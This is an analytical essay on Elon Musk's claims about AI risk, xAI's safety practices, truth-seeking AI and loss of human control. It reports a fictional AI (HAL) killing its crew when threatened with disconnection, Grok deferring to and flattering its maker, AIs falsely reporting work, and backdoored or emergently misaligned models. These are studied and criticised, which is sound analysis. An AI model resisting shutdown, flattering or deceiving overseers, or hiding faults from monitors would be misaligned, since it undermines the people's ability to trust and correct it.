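Musk supplied some of the best evidence that staying out would have made a difference. He told the students that in early 2024 xAI had needed 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working together to train its models, and that suppliers had estimated the job would take 18 to 24 months. He decided that xAI had to finish in six to be competitive. His staff found a disused Electrolux factory in Memphis, but it had only 15 of the 150 megawatts of power they needed, so they rented generators. They also rented about a quarter of the mobile cooling equipment in the United States. Musk believed that nobody else had trained a model on so many of these chips at once that year. By June 2025 the site had 230,000 advanced chips, and a second one nearby was about to start up 110,000 more.

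xAI, a newcomer, had shown its rivals how to build a very large cluster in a fraction of the expected time, and had given them one more product to beat. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) describes an accelerating race among xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and others to release faster, more reliable AI and satisfy investors' "wild expectations".

In xAI's defence, it may for a while have spread the same scarce supply of advanced chips and experienced researchers over more companies, and it could even have slowed the leaders down. OpenAI and Google could not use the chips that xAI bought in 2024, and most of xAI's founding team had come from Google or DeepMind. This effect probably fades, since high demand gives chipmakers a reason to expand and high pay draws more people into the field. xAI's net effect on when superintelligence arrives is hard to measure, but a company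 of its size probably had some effect.

Musk's claim that he can't slow robotics is weaker still. On *All-In* he said no supply chain for humanoid robots existed, so Tesla had to create one. He said it could not buy the actuators, the motors and gearboxes that move the joints, "for any amount of money". He expected each robot to cost about $20,000 to make once production reached a million a year, and he thought Optimus might be taking up more of his attention than anything else. Other companies are building humanoid robots too, and his conversation with Tan had touched on the dozen or so that Huang had shown on stage. But if Tesla is solving problems that nobody else has solved, the robots would presumably arrive later without it.

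### What would show that xAI steers anything

A participant could steer in two ways, by making its own AI safer or by changing what other companies do. Musk mostly claims the first. He told Rogan that nobody will ultimately control a digital superintelligence, any more than a chimpanzee controls humans, but that "it matters how you build the AI" and which values its makers instil (Speak AI, *#2404*). At the Grok 4 launch he had compared AI to a "super genius child that ultimately will outsmart you", according to TRT World's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4*. The child comparison suits his argument better, because parents shape a child who will outgrow them, while chimpanzees had no part in forming human values. It also suggests that the result is uncertain, since children often reject what their parents taught them.

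Musk offered Rogan one piece of evidence that steering works, a study in which, he said, Grok was the only model that valued human lives equally. He needs outside tests of this kind to support his argument, but how a model answers questions in 2025 is weak evidence of how a far more capable one would behave. He also said that getting Grok to tell the truth had taken "an immense amount of effort" and that xAI had made breakthroughs only recently.

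Other evidence from 2025 is less encouraging. xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it had searched for what xAI or Musk might have said in order to match their views. This shows that a developer can influence a model unintentionally, which is different from steering it. Fortune (2025) reported that explanation on 17 July and also found that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report, which describes the dangers a developer tested for. Publishing one is among the easiest ways for a company to show that it is more careful than its rivals. Two weeks later xAI agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European code, but most of its main competitors signed it too.

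A story Musk told Rogan also counts against the idea that taking part brings influence. He had once called Demis Hassabis to complain that Gemini, Google's model, was misrepresenting history. Hassabis replied that his team had not done this and that another team at Google had altered the model afterwards. If the man in charge of building Google's AI could not decide how it behaved, taking part in the industry does not guarantee influence over it. Musk could answer that he has firmer control of xAI than Hassabis had of Google.

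Stronger evidence would be a decision that put xAI at a disadvantage, such as delaying a model because of a safety test while a rival released its own. Such a decision is difficult because Musk, by his account of Memphis, believed xAI had to match its rivals' pace to matter at all. That pace leaves less time for the careful work that is supposed to justify taking part.

### Whether a safer competitor lowers the risk

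A laboratory that steers its own AI well might still leave the world in more danger. In an invented example, whoever builds superintelligence first decides the outcome, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if an existing laboratory gets there first but 10 percent if xAI does. If xAI becomes one of five competitors with equal chances, its entry lowers the overall risk from 20 to 18 percent. If it is one of ten, the risk falls only to 19 percent, because a safety advantage matters less when the competitor that has it is less likely to finish first. If the extra competition makes everyone hurry, and this raises the risk by more than those one or two points, xAI's entry leaves people worse off even though its own AI is half as likely to cause a catastrophe.

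The calculation changes if there is no single winner. Musk expected several superintelligent systems to exist at once, and any of them might then cause a catastrophe. If five laboratories each carry an independent risk of about 4.4 percent, the combined risk is 20 percent. Adding a sixth laboratory with half the risk of each of the others raises the total to nearly 22 percent, because the risk from the other five stays the same. The sixth would help only if its AI could protect people from the other five, or if its example made those laboratories safer.

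Tan gave the best reply to this when he told Musk that competing models remove what Tan saw as the worst case, in which AI improves very quickly in one person's hands. Musk agreed that no single AI was likely to get far ahead of the others. That is an advantage for anyone who fears a monopoly more than an accident, as Musk often has. But when the conversation turned to whether these systems would do scientific research or attack one another, Musk said they would probably do both.

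### Who else can use the argument

Anyone who thinks AI is coming anyway and trusts their own values more than their rivals' can follow the same four steps to the same conclusion, including people Musk would not want developing AI. He made his case to a hall full of future engineers and ended the interview by inviting those interested in xAI to get in touch.

Musk's own history shows how this reasoning can produce more AI laboratories. He helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, came to see OpenAI as a danger too, and then founded xAI as a counterweight to both. Each decision is understandable on its own, but together they turned one leading laboratory into three, and by Musk's own account OpenAI did not stay on the course he intended. A future critic of xAI could use the same reasoning to start a fourth.

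Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, similarly argues that powerful AI is probably coming, so developers who take the dangers seriously should be among the leaders. Its supporters add that researchers need access to the most capable models to learn how they fail, and that a leading company can set standards for others. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety measures to the abilities of its models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months. This suggests that Anthropic influenced them, although governments were asking for such policies at the time and both companies might have written them anyway. The argument has not convinced everyone who worked at Anthropic, as Jacob Coxon's resignation showed.

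These conditions would at least distinguish some entrants from others. A company could claim the argument only if it were measurably safer than its rivals and supported rules that would bind everyone, itself included. Musk has a fair case on rules, because he had backed California's SB 1047 when OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Wanting everyone to slow down while refusing to do so alone is also not hypocritical, just as a person can vote for higher taxes without paying extra in the meantime. He had much less to show on measurable safety by the end of 2025.

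The choice between spectator and participant also leaves out most of what Musk had done about AI. He had signed the pause letter, addressed senators, talked to a prime minister and supported a bill, none of which required him to own an AI company. In early 2025 he was advising the US president. He could also have promised that xAI and Tesla would slow down if their main rivals did. If he was right that nobody would accept, he would have lost nothing by offering. He returned to the idea of slowing down in 2026.

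### From a better design to a place among the builders

In November 2023, Fortune (2023) listed preventing the extinction of mankind among Musk's stated aims for xAI. His theory of the curious AI explained how the company would do this. On this view, humanity's chances depended on somebody building the right kind of AI, and he founded xAI to build it.

In 2023 he already believed that nobody would agree to a pause, as Mollman reported from Paris, and that belief explained why he needed a better design. In June 2025 it was enough on its own to explain why he was taking part. At the Grok 4 launch he said he hoped to witness the outcome, without suggesting that it was his to decide. He returned to the older reason in the conversation with Rogan, but claimed only that a participant "can try" to influence AI.

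Musk's newer position is harder to refute because it does not depend on xAI making safer AI. If Grok turned out to be no more truthful or friendly to people than its rivals, xAI would have failed by the standard he set in 2023, but he could still prefer being a participant to being a spectator.

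## The claim that AI trained to lie is the main danger, February 2024 to spring 2026

Musk wanted to take part in AI development partly to build a truthful AI. In December 2022 he called training AI to lie "deadly" without saying who would die or how. He began to explain this in February 2024, and by October 2025 he was calling truthfulness the most important part of AI safety.

### Google's pictures

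In February 2024 users of Gemini, Google's chatbot, noticed that it drew the US Founding Fathers and other historical figures as people of colour. Musk called Gemini "woke" and "racist" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). On 22 February Google stopped the tool from generating pictures of people. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, said Google had designed it to reflect users all over the world. He said this worked for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, but that history had "more nuance".

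That night Musk wrote that he was glad Google had overplayed its hand, because the pictures had exposed its "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming", according to The News International's *Elon Musk slams Google's Gemini as 'racist, sexist' amid AI bot wars*. He was right that the pictures were historically false, but it is less clear that they were lies, since Krawczyk described a general instruction that his team had failed to limit, not an attempt to deceive.

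Another answer from Gemini gave Musk the example he has used ever since. A user asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a well-known transgender woman, by calling her a man if that would stop a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini answered no. On 25 February Musk called this "extremely alarming", because Google was going to build Gemini into all its products. He said a senior Google executive had told him a fix would take a few months, but he doubted it would work unless Google fired the people responsible. In March he summed up the problem as "AI mirrors the mistakes of its creators", a remark quoted in The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (2024).

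But The Daily Dot reported that Grok, Musk's own chatbot, had given one user almost the same answer, that nobody should misgender Jenner "to stop a nuclear apocalypse or for any other reason". Other users got more nuanced replies from Grok. Musk had presented Grok as the alternative to "woke" AI, so its makers' politics can hardly explain the answer. A likelier cause is that the two companies had trained their models on much of the same internet text.

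### From a bad answer to extinction

In February 2025 Musk told Joe Rogan that the example could end in human extinction. If developers taught an AI that misgendering was the worst thing that could happen, it might make sure that nobody was ever misgendered again: "we'll just annihilate all humans" (Musk Wiki). He repeated the story on Rogan's podcast on 31 October and added a second one, in which an all-powerful AI that had learned that everyone must be diverse might conclude that straight white men should not exist, and would then execute him and Rogan. *Elon Musk Claims 'Straight, White Men' Could Be Executed By AI* (Smart, 2025) quotes the second story and Musk's remedy, an AI that is "maximally truth-seeking" and that nobody forces "to believe things that are false".

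The story describes a real kind of failure, but one that does not involve a lie. "Misgendering is the worst thing that can happen" is a value judgement, and the imaginary AI draws a valid conclusion from it. Researchers have long worried about machines that pursue a badly chosen goal literally, and almost any goal can illustrate this. An AI whose only goal was to end cancer could succeed by killing everyone. So could an AI that treated falsehood as the worst thing in the world, because people say false things every day.

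Musk had also changed Gemini's answer. He told Rogan that Gemini and ChatGPT, when asked which was worse, had ranked misgendering Jenner above a nuclear war in which everyone dies. The user in 2024 had asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender her to prevent the war. Someone who believes that some acts are forbidden whatever the result can refuse to torture a prisoner to save a city without thinking that the torture is worse than the city's destruction. Gemini's answer was evidence of a rule against misgendering people, which gives a machine no reason to kill those who might do it, since the rule covers only the machine's own words. Musk's story requires a machine whose goal is to reduce the total amount of misgendering in the world. An AI that kept the rule even when breaking it would prevent a nuclear war would still be dangerous, but people would die because it failed to act.

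Musk came closer to a claim about lying when he discussed Gemini's pictures. According to Speak AI, he told Rogan that Gemini knew the Founding Fathers were not a group of diverse women but had been told to show them that way. He said that forcing a model to believe a lie "can drive AI crazy". He also said that Google had since taught Gemini not to give such answers, but that its underlying beliefs remained.

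### HAL and the incompatible axioms

In January 2026, on Peter Diamandis's podcast *Moonshots*, Musk named truth, curiosity and beauty as the values an AI needs. He said truth would keep it from going insane and curiosity would lead it to foster humanity. He explained both ideas at greater length in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published on 5 February.

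In Patel's interview, Musk defined a politically correct AI as one that "says things that it doesn't believe". He said that programming an AI to lie, or giving it "axioms that are incompatible", could make it "go insane and do terrible things". His example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of the crew. As Musk told it, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to the monolith, an alien object, but also to keep them from learning what it was, so it concluded that it had to deliver them dead. Musk thought Arthur C. Clarke, who co-wrote the story, had meant to say "don't make the AI lie".

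The example of HAL completed Musk's argument. In his view, when developers reward a model for saying what its own data show to be false, the model has to work from contradictory premises. A chatbot then gives a silly answer, but a far more powerful system could act to satisfy all the premises in a way that nobody intended. An AI with true and consistent premises would avoid this, and if it were also curious about the universe, it would want to preserve humanity.

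Logicians have a precise version of the step from contradiction to madness. If a system accepts both P and not-P, it can infer "P or Q" from P, where Q is any sentence, and then infer Q from "P or Q" and not-P. A logical machine with one contradiction among its axioms could therefore prove that it should kill everyone, and also that it should not. But language models generate text from patterns learned in training rather than by deriving theorems from axioms, and their training data are full of contradictions. People also hold inconsistent beliefs, and most do not go mad as a result. Logic alone therefore cannot show that contradictions make a language model dangerous.

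The HAL example does not quite fit either, because HAL's beliefs about the mission were true and its orders were to hide them from the crew. Clarke's novel partly supports Musk, since the strain of concealing the truth makes HAL malfunction. But HAL starts killing when the crew plan to disconnect it, so self-preservation matters too. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz instead reads Musk's version of the story as a case of HAL giving people what they asked for rather than what they wanted. On that reading, the orders would have been just as deadly without any deception. An order to deliver the astronauts without wasting any oxygen, for example, could also have led HAL to kill them.

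Musk didn't always treat lying as the main danger. In the same interview he said that government was "maybe the biggest danger" of AI and robotics going wrong, because it has a monopoly on violence.

### What happens when developers train a model badly

Experiments give good support to the idea that bad training in one area can make a model behave badly in others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, further trained models on one narrow task, writing code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, and some wrote that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

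The controls in that experiment matter for Musk's claim. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. Flawed output alone was not enough to cause it. One plausible explanation is that training a model to put flaws in a user's code without warning makes it more like a malicious assistant in general, while training it to help with a lesson does not. If so, training a chatbot to be tactful may be more like training it to help with a lesson than training it to hide flaws in code, even when tact leads it to say something untrue.

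*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a later experiment that measured honesty directly. Researchers trained a version of Meta's Llama model on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and its score on MASK, a test of whether a model says what it believes, fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. The researchers then used two methods to adjust the model's internal activity towards honesty while it ran.

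| Version of the model | Honesty score | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bad training | 56.3% | 0% |
| After the bad training | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| Steered towards honesty, first method | 79.4% | 24.2% |
| Steered towards honesty, second method | 74.6% | 20.8% |

Musk could point out that dishonesty and misalignment rose together, and that making the model more honest roughly halved the misalignment under the second method. But greater honesty was not enough to remove the misalignment in this model. Both steered versions were much more honest than the original, yet they gave misaligned answers in more than a fifth of cases, while the original gave none.

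*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of Musk's claim and reports that training language models against their own beliefs can make them misaligned. It also reviews other studies that produced the same effect with bad medical advice, advice on extreme sports, and reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn a high score in training. In one study, the rewards had no harmful content. Training a model against its beliefs is therefore one of several causes of misalignment.

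One of those studies also gives some support to what Musk said about Gemini's hidden beliefs. Dubiński and colleagues trained models that misbehaved only when a prompt contained certain words or resembled their training data. Further training on harmless material hid the problem from general tests, but it returned when prompts had those features. This shows that a developer can hide a fault without removing it, but not that Google did so.

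None of these experiments trained a model on progressive norms. They make the general mechanism Musk described more believable than it was in 2022, but they give no reason to think that training a model to be politically correct is worse than training it on careless financial advice.

### The value of a life

Musk supported his claim that other companies' models already had dangerous values with the study he had cited to Rogan in Grok's favour. He said the study showed that ChatGPT rated a white man from Germany as 20 times less valuable than a black man from Nigeria.

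He seems to have combined two studies. A week before the interview, the online magazine Pirate Wires had published work by Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous writer who put thousands of moral dilemmas to different models. Most models' answers gave less weight to white people, men and US immigration officers than to others, and only Grok's treated everyone about equally. Arctotherium followed a method from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, advises xAI. That study compared people by country rather than race, and found that GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, gave Nigerian lives about 20 times as much weight as American lives.

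Nobody asked GPT-4o for this ratio directly, and when asked outright, it may deny preferring any country. The researchers gave it a long series of forced choices between outcomes such as saving some number of people in one country or some number in another. From its choices they estimated how much utility, or value, it gave to each outcome. For N lives in country X they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

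where a measures how strongly the model responds to numbers and b how much it favours the country. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their utilities are equal. If a is the same for both, this ratio is e raised to the power (b₁ − b₂)/a.

Because the ratio is exponential, a moderate preference can produce a very large one. If b differs by 1.15 between two countries and a is 1, one life in the favoured country is worth about 3 in the other. If a is 0.5, because the model's choices depend less on how many people are at stake, the same difference in b produces a ratio of about 10. A shocking exchange rate may therefore partly reflect how poorly the model takes numbers into account.

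Forcing the model to choose also affects the result. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison with a no-preference option added, and the headline findings disappeared. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, changing only the task in which the question appeared, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. Exchange rates between outcomes, including lives in different regions, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A change of that size would not remove a twentyfold gap, but it is too large to treat such a ratio as a fixed preference of the model.

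These preferences may also have little effect on what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared 8,400 pairs of work samples. In each pair, one sample was linked to an outcome the model ranked highly and the other to an outcome it ranked low. In blind judging, the work linked to preferred outcomes was not clearly better, even though the model ranked the two outcomes far apart.

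Musk was right that AI models have political leanings. Mazeika and colleagues tested models on 150 US policy proposals and found that their preferences clustered together, which fits earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. They suspected that the cause was the text all the models had trained on. Musk gave Rogan the same explanation, saying that a model repeats what is on the internet unless its developers "actively push for the truth". He also claimed that Google had programmed its chatbot to lie. A company can stop telling its model to lie, but to correct for errors in the training text, it must decide which of the things people have written are wrong.

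The finding about Grok also proves less than Musk wanted. The equal value of all human lives is a moral principle that no evidence about the world could establish. If xAI trained Grok to respect it, as Arctotherium suspected, the company chose a good value and taught it successfully. Google was trying to do the same when it told Gemini to show people of every background.

### True beliefs and good goals

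Patel raised a related objection in February. He said that Soviet and Nazi scientists had been rigorous about physics, and that nobody would have wanted them to become more powerful. Musk replied that a scientist stuck in a system doesn't necessarily believe in it, and gave the example of the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, whom the Nazis had nearly executed. Patel asked, "But then he helped them, right?" Musk said that people who cannot escape a system will do physics within it.

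That reply concedes Patel's point. Von Braun's understanding of physics made his rockets fly, but other people chose London as the target. Accurate beliefs make an agent better at reaching its goals, whatever they are. Philosophers have made the same point since David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that facts alone do not imply what anyone ought to do.

Musk also uses "truth-seeking" for two different qualities, knowing what is true and saying it. A skilled liar has the first without the second, and needs accurate beliefs to know which lies will work. Patel raised this problem in a question about reward hacking. An AI might design a rocket engine that no human could fully check and falsely claim to have followed its instructions. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", since an engine built on false physics will fail. Patel replied that an AI could be right about physics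 and still fool people about what it had done. Musk said that people fool one another all the time, which is true but gives no reason to trust the AI.

His more practical answer was that xAI was building "debuggers" to trace a mistake or attempted deception to its origin inside the model, and he praised Anthropic's work in this area. Such tools would address Patel's problem more directly than a commitment to truth does. Mowshowitz alludes to a risk in using them. If developers punish a model in training whenever the tool detects deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways the tool misses.

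Musk did not say his approach was certain to work. He told Patel that "these things are only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying. That is a sound reason to prefer a truthful AI to a dishonest one, but to show that truthfulness makes superintelligence safe enough to build, he would have to address how likely the approach is to work.

### More interesting than rocks

Curiosity, not truth, is the part of Musk's plan that gives an AI a reason to keep people alive. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said that humanity is more interesting than no humanity. He told Patel that anything trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, and that Mars, although he loves it, is "kind of boring" because it is mostly rocks.

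Patel agreed that people are more interesting than rocks but doubted that they are more interesting than everything an AI could make from the same atoms. Musk answered that an AI that killed everyone would gain very little, perhaps slightly more identical robots, and would lose all the information humanity contains.

This is the best part of his argument. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so an AI that could build solar panels throughout the solar system would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. Even a slight interest in people could then be enough to save them. But in an AI's early years, nearly all its factories and power plants would be on Earth, where people could switch it off or build a rival, so that is when it would give up the most by leaving them alone.

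Mowshowitz asks why the robots would have to be identical, since an AI that valued variety could build a million different kinds. He also points out that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere", so an AI that only wanted to understand the universe might prefer a simpler universe.

Even an AI that finds people fascinating might harm them. Patel observed that humans also want to understand the universe and have not helped chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that people have set up protected areas for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them. But for decades American scientists also infected chimpanzees with human diseases, because their similarity to people made them useful for research. A curious AI might keep a few thousand humans in a reserve or start a war to see how people behave. Humanity would survive in either case, but it would permanently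 lose its future, which is a catastrophe under the broad definition of existential risk.

Chimpanzees are protected now mainly because many people care about their suffering. Musk seems to want something similar from AI, since he told Rogan in October that it should love humanity. Love for humanity would protect people far more than curiosity would, but it doesn't follow from wanting to understand the universe, so xAI would have to train it separately. Musk told Patel that he would remind Grok, "that's your daddy", and tell it not to forget to expand human consciousness.

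In the same conversation he said it would be foolish to think people could keep control of a vastly greater intelligence. If he is right, the values developers give an AI may be the only protection left, and a mistake in choosing them could be permanent.

### Grok as the test

Musk described to Rogan how developers make a model "woke". Human tutors tell it which answers are good or bad, and it adjusts. Developers make a model truthful in the same way, so the result depends on who judges the answers. Musk told Patel that Grok should say things that are "correct, not politically correct", and that its axioms should be as close to true as possible. He did not say how xAI would settle a dispute about what is true.

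In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk replied on X that this was "objectively false" and that Grok was repeating the traditional media. A few days later he announced that xAI would use Grok to rewrite all human knowledge, correct its errors and train the next model on the result. Training data may well need correcting, but if a company's owner decides which answers count as errors, the model will learn his mistakes along with his insights, as Musk himself had said of Google.

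The month before, on 14 May, Grok had begun to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject on which Musk has often posted, in replies to questions about baseball and other unrelated matters. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's instructions and to monitor the bot around the clock. Forcing a chatbot to make a claim was close to what Musk had accused Google of doing, and as he would have predicted, the claim spread to replies where it made no sense. The replies were absurd rather than dangerous, although a chatbot has few ways to do serious harm.

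Grok's antisemitic posts of 8 July 2025, in which it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", fit his theory less well. xAI apologised and said that for 16 hours a change to the bot's software had left it open to copying extremist posts by X users. The company blamed, among other things, instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct. The second instruction was meant to prevent the fault that Musk feared most. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users.

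Grok 4 is a more instructive case because it tended to look up Musk's views before giving its own, though no one had told it to. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions, and so had tried to agree with its maker. The company said it had changed Grok's instructions to stop this.

The pattern continued in milder forms. When Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, in October 2025, a reporter for The New York Times found that some entries appeared to match his views, including the one on gender transition, as Smart notes. In November, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said people had manipulated it with hostile prompts into saying "absurdly positive things" about him. Even if that is true, an AI that users can easily talk into flattery is not yet reliably truthful.

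None of this shows that Grok is less truthful overall than its rivals, which have failures of their own. Comparisons between models are improving. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, for instance, asks several 2026 models, including Grok 4.3, which people, companies and countries they trust or would like to see gain influence. It presents each pair in both orders and counts a choice that changes with the order as a tie. Such a test can show whether a model favours its maker, but not which preferences would be correct.

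### "Everyone's job is safety"

In February 2026, days after the Patel interview, The Verge reported on departures from xAI. A former employee said that "safety is a dead org at xAI" and that its models got little review beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. A second source said that engineers released changes immediately, and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship. Both sources were anonymous, and former employees may have grievances. But Mowshowitz points out that an organisation chart Musk had shared did not include a safety team.

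Musk replied to Mowshowitz on X that xAI had no separate safety department "because everyone's job is safety". He wrote that such departments were fake and had no power, and that companies set them up to reassure outsiders. He said that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety team either, yet made the safest car and the safest rocket. Mowshowitz replied that Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team and that SpaceX has people who work on flight safety and mission assurance. He agreed that safety should be everyone's job, but thought this was no reason to do without specialists.

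Musk's complaint about powerless departments is fair, because a safety team that cannot delay a release may do little except make a company look responsible. The obvious remedy is to give the team that power, because if safety is everyone's job, nobody in particular is responsible for refusing a release. Musk's own argument for a referee supports this, since engineers with a deadline are under much the same pressure as companies in a race.

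If the second source described Musk's attitude correctly, that attitude follows naturally from his theory of the danger. Someone who thinks AI becomes deadly when developers stop it from saying what it believes will see many restrictions as a threat to safety. Some restrictions make models evasive or dishonest, and xAI is right to remove those, but a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent isn't lying.

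## Loss of human control and peer review between laboratories, spring and summer 2026

In April 2026 Musk testified in Oakland that OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission by turning from a non-profit into a business (Washington Examiner, *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*, 2026). A jury rejected his lawsuit the next month (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

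On 28 April, his first day on the stand, Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all". According to Roytburg (2026), he used *The Terminator* to illustrate the bad outcome and *Star Trek* to illustrate the good one. The oath adds little to such a statement, because a witness can hardly lie about what a technology "could" do in the way he could lie about a meeting with a president. Musk also had a reason to stress the danger, because the more dangerous AI is, the more it matters whether OpenAI kept its promises.

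The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said of the jury, "They got it. It's enough," according to SFist's *In OpenAI Trial Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know* (2026). The Mendocino Voice reported that she also barred Musk's expert witness, Stuart Russell, from giving his opinion on the likelihood of a catastrophe or of extinction, but allowed most of the rest of his report. Russell had declined to give senators a p(doom) in 2023.

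Musk went further than usual in court when he said, "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe," as quoted in TechRadar's *‘The worst-case situation is where it is a Terminator situation’*. In February he had told Dwarkesh Patel that his approach to safety offered only probabilities. Musk also tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of his questioning, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

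### "I think it is unlikely"

Within three months, he had become much less sure that he could control anything. On 20 July he spoke for 90 minutes with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, at a Tesla factory in Texas. The magazine published the conversation on 23 July as *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). It was his first long interview since SpaceX, which now owned xAI, went public.

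Musk expected AI to exceed "the sum of human intelligence" in roughly five years and to be far beyond it in ten. When Minton Beddoes asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control by then, he said he thought it unlikely that they would be. He compared people to chimpanzees, as he had with Joe Rogan, but this time he gave a date. He said it would be "an exercise in vanity" to think that he would be controlling an AI vastly smarter than himself. He expected his majority of the votes at SpaceX to let him direct the company only until AI was in charge, after which, he said, controlling companies "won't really matter".

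Musk repeated the remedy he had given Patel and Rogan, that developers should give AI good values so that it cares about people and wants them to prosper. He still thought truth-seeking and curiosity mattered most, and he thought AI would probably turn out that way.

Minton Beddoes reminded Musk that about ten years earlier he had been terrified of AI that rapidly improves itself, and had said people would at best become its pet Labradors. Musk replied, "Well, Labradors are pretty happy creatures."

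It was a joke, but it matches the future he was describing, which is hard to reconcile with his probabilities. The broad definition of existential risk includes a permanent loss of human influence over the future, even if everyone is prosperous. Anyone who accepts that definition and shares Musk's forecast should put the chance of existential catastrophe above 50 percent. Musk's 10 to 20 percent makes sense only if it measures something narrower, such as the chance of annihilation, and treats a future of happy Labradors as a success.

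Whether to count them there is a question of values. Most people have almost no influence over the direction of the world today. Musk made a similar point when Minton Beddoes worried that a few powerful people were shaping it, asking, "When wasn't that the case?" A person who is healthy, free and rich may not care much who runs the power stations. But voters can remove a bad government, while people who had lost control to an AI could not replace it, just as a dog can't replace its owner. If the values that developers gave the AI turned out to be slightly wrong, those people would have no way to correct the mistake.

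Musk recommended Iain Banks's Culture novels as the best picture of an AI future he had read. In these books, vast AIs called Minds run a society in which nobody lacks anything. Minton Beddoes had started reading them on his advice and found that future unappealing because she thought the humans had no agency. Musk insisted that they had some.

### The figure he did not repeat

Minton Beddoes raised the 10 to 20 percent estimate twice. First she quoted what Musk had told Ted Cruz and asked whether he had changed his mind, since he now seemed relaxed. "I still think there's risk associated with AI and robots," he said. "It's not zero." He added that his "philosophical conclusion" was to look on the bright side.

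She then asked Musk whether he still saw a 10 to 20 percent chance that killer robots would end humanity. He answered that everyone is dead in the long run. He described the heat death of the universe, the state physicists expect once its energy has spread out evenly and nothing more can happen, and concluded that life "really is all about the journey, because the destination is terrible".

Musk gave no number of his own in the interview, but several reports say he repeated his earlier one. Fong wrote that he had given 10 to 20 percent again. *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of a ten-minute clip with a summary above it, says he maintained the figure and lists it among his "numbers and commitments", timed at one minute and 53 seconds into the clip, when Minton Beddoes was speaking. The text of 赵's *马斯克最新访谈*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, says only that he did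 not deny the risk, but its subheading presents the figure as his.

Musk may well still have believed his earlier estimate. He had every chance to say that the figure was out of date, and he didn't, but changing the subject when asked a question does not confirm an earlier answer. His interview with Garry Tan in June 2025 is much better evidence that he held the estimate. By July 2026 he had returned to the wording he used in May 2023, before he had ever given a percentage.

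The appeal to heat death does not answer the question either. The last stars will burn for trillions of years, and Minton Beddoes was asking about ten. "But 10 years is not very far," she told him. The certainty of an eventual end does not make an early one unimportant, just as people who know they will die still have a reason to wear seat belts. If, as Musk says, the destination is terrible and only the journey counts, then extinction in 2036 would destroy everything that counts.

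It also conflicts with the purpose he gave for his life's work later in the same conversation, to "propagate consciousness into the future to the maximum degree possible". Someone with that goal should care more than almost anyone about a one in ten chance of losing it within a decade. The phrase about the long run was also a poor choice, because John Maynard Keynes wrote that "in the long run we are all dead" to criticize fellow economists who used the distant future as an excuse for ignoring immediate problems.

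Minton Beddoes's ten-year limit is shorter than that of Geoffrey Hinton, the source of the figure. According to Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, Hinton puts the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20 percent within three decades. Spread evenly over thirty years, that is a risk of 0.35 to 0.74 percent a year. This is about a third of the yearly risk implied by Musk's answer to Cruz, even over ten years, the longest period he gave. Musk had presented himself as agreeing with Hinton, but the time limit he gave Cruz made his estimate considerably more pessimistic.

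### The rocket

Minton Beddoes tried once more, asking Musk whether he would get into one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of blowing up and killing him. In the transcript of the full interview, Musk answers, "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it," and adds that people can only try to "minimize the probability of the bad outcome".

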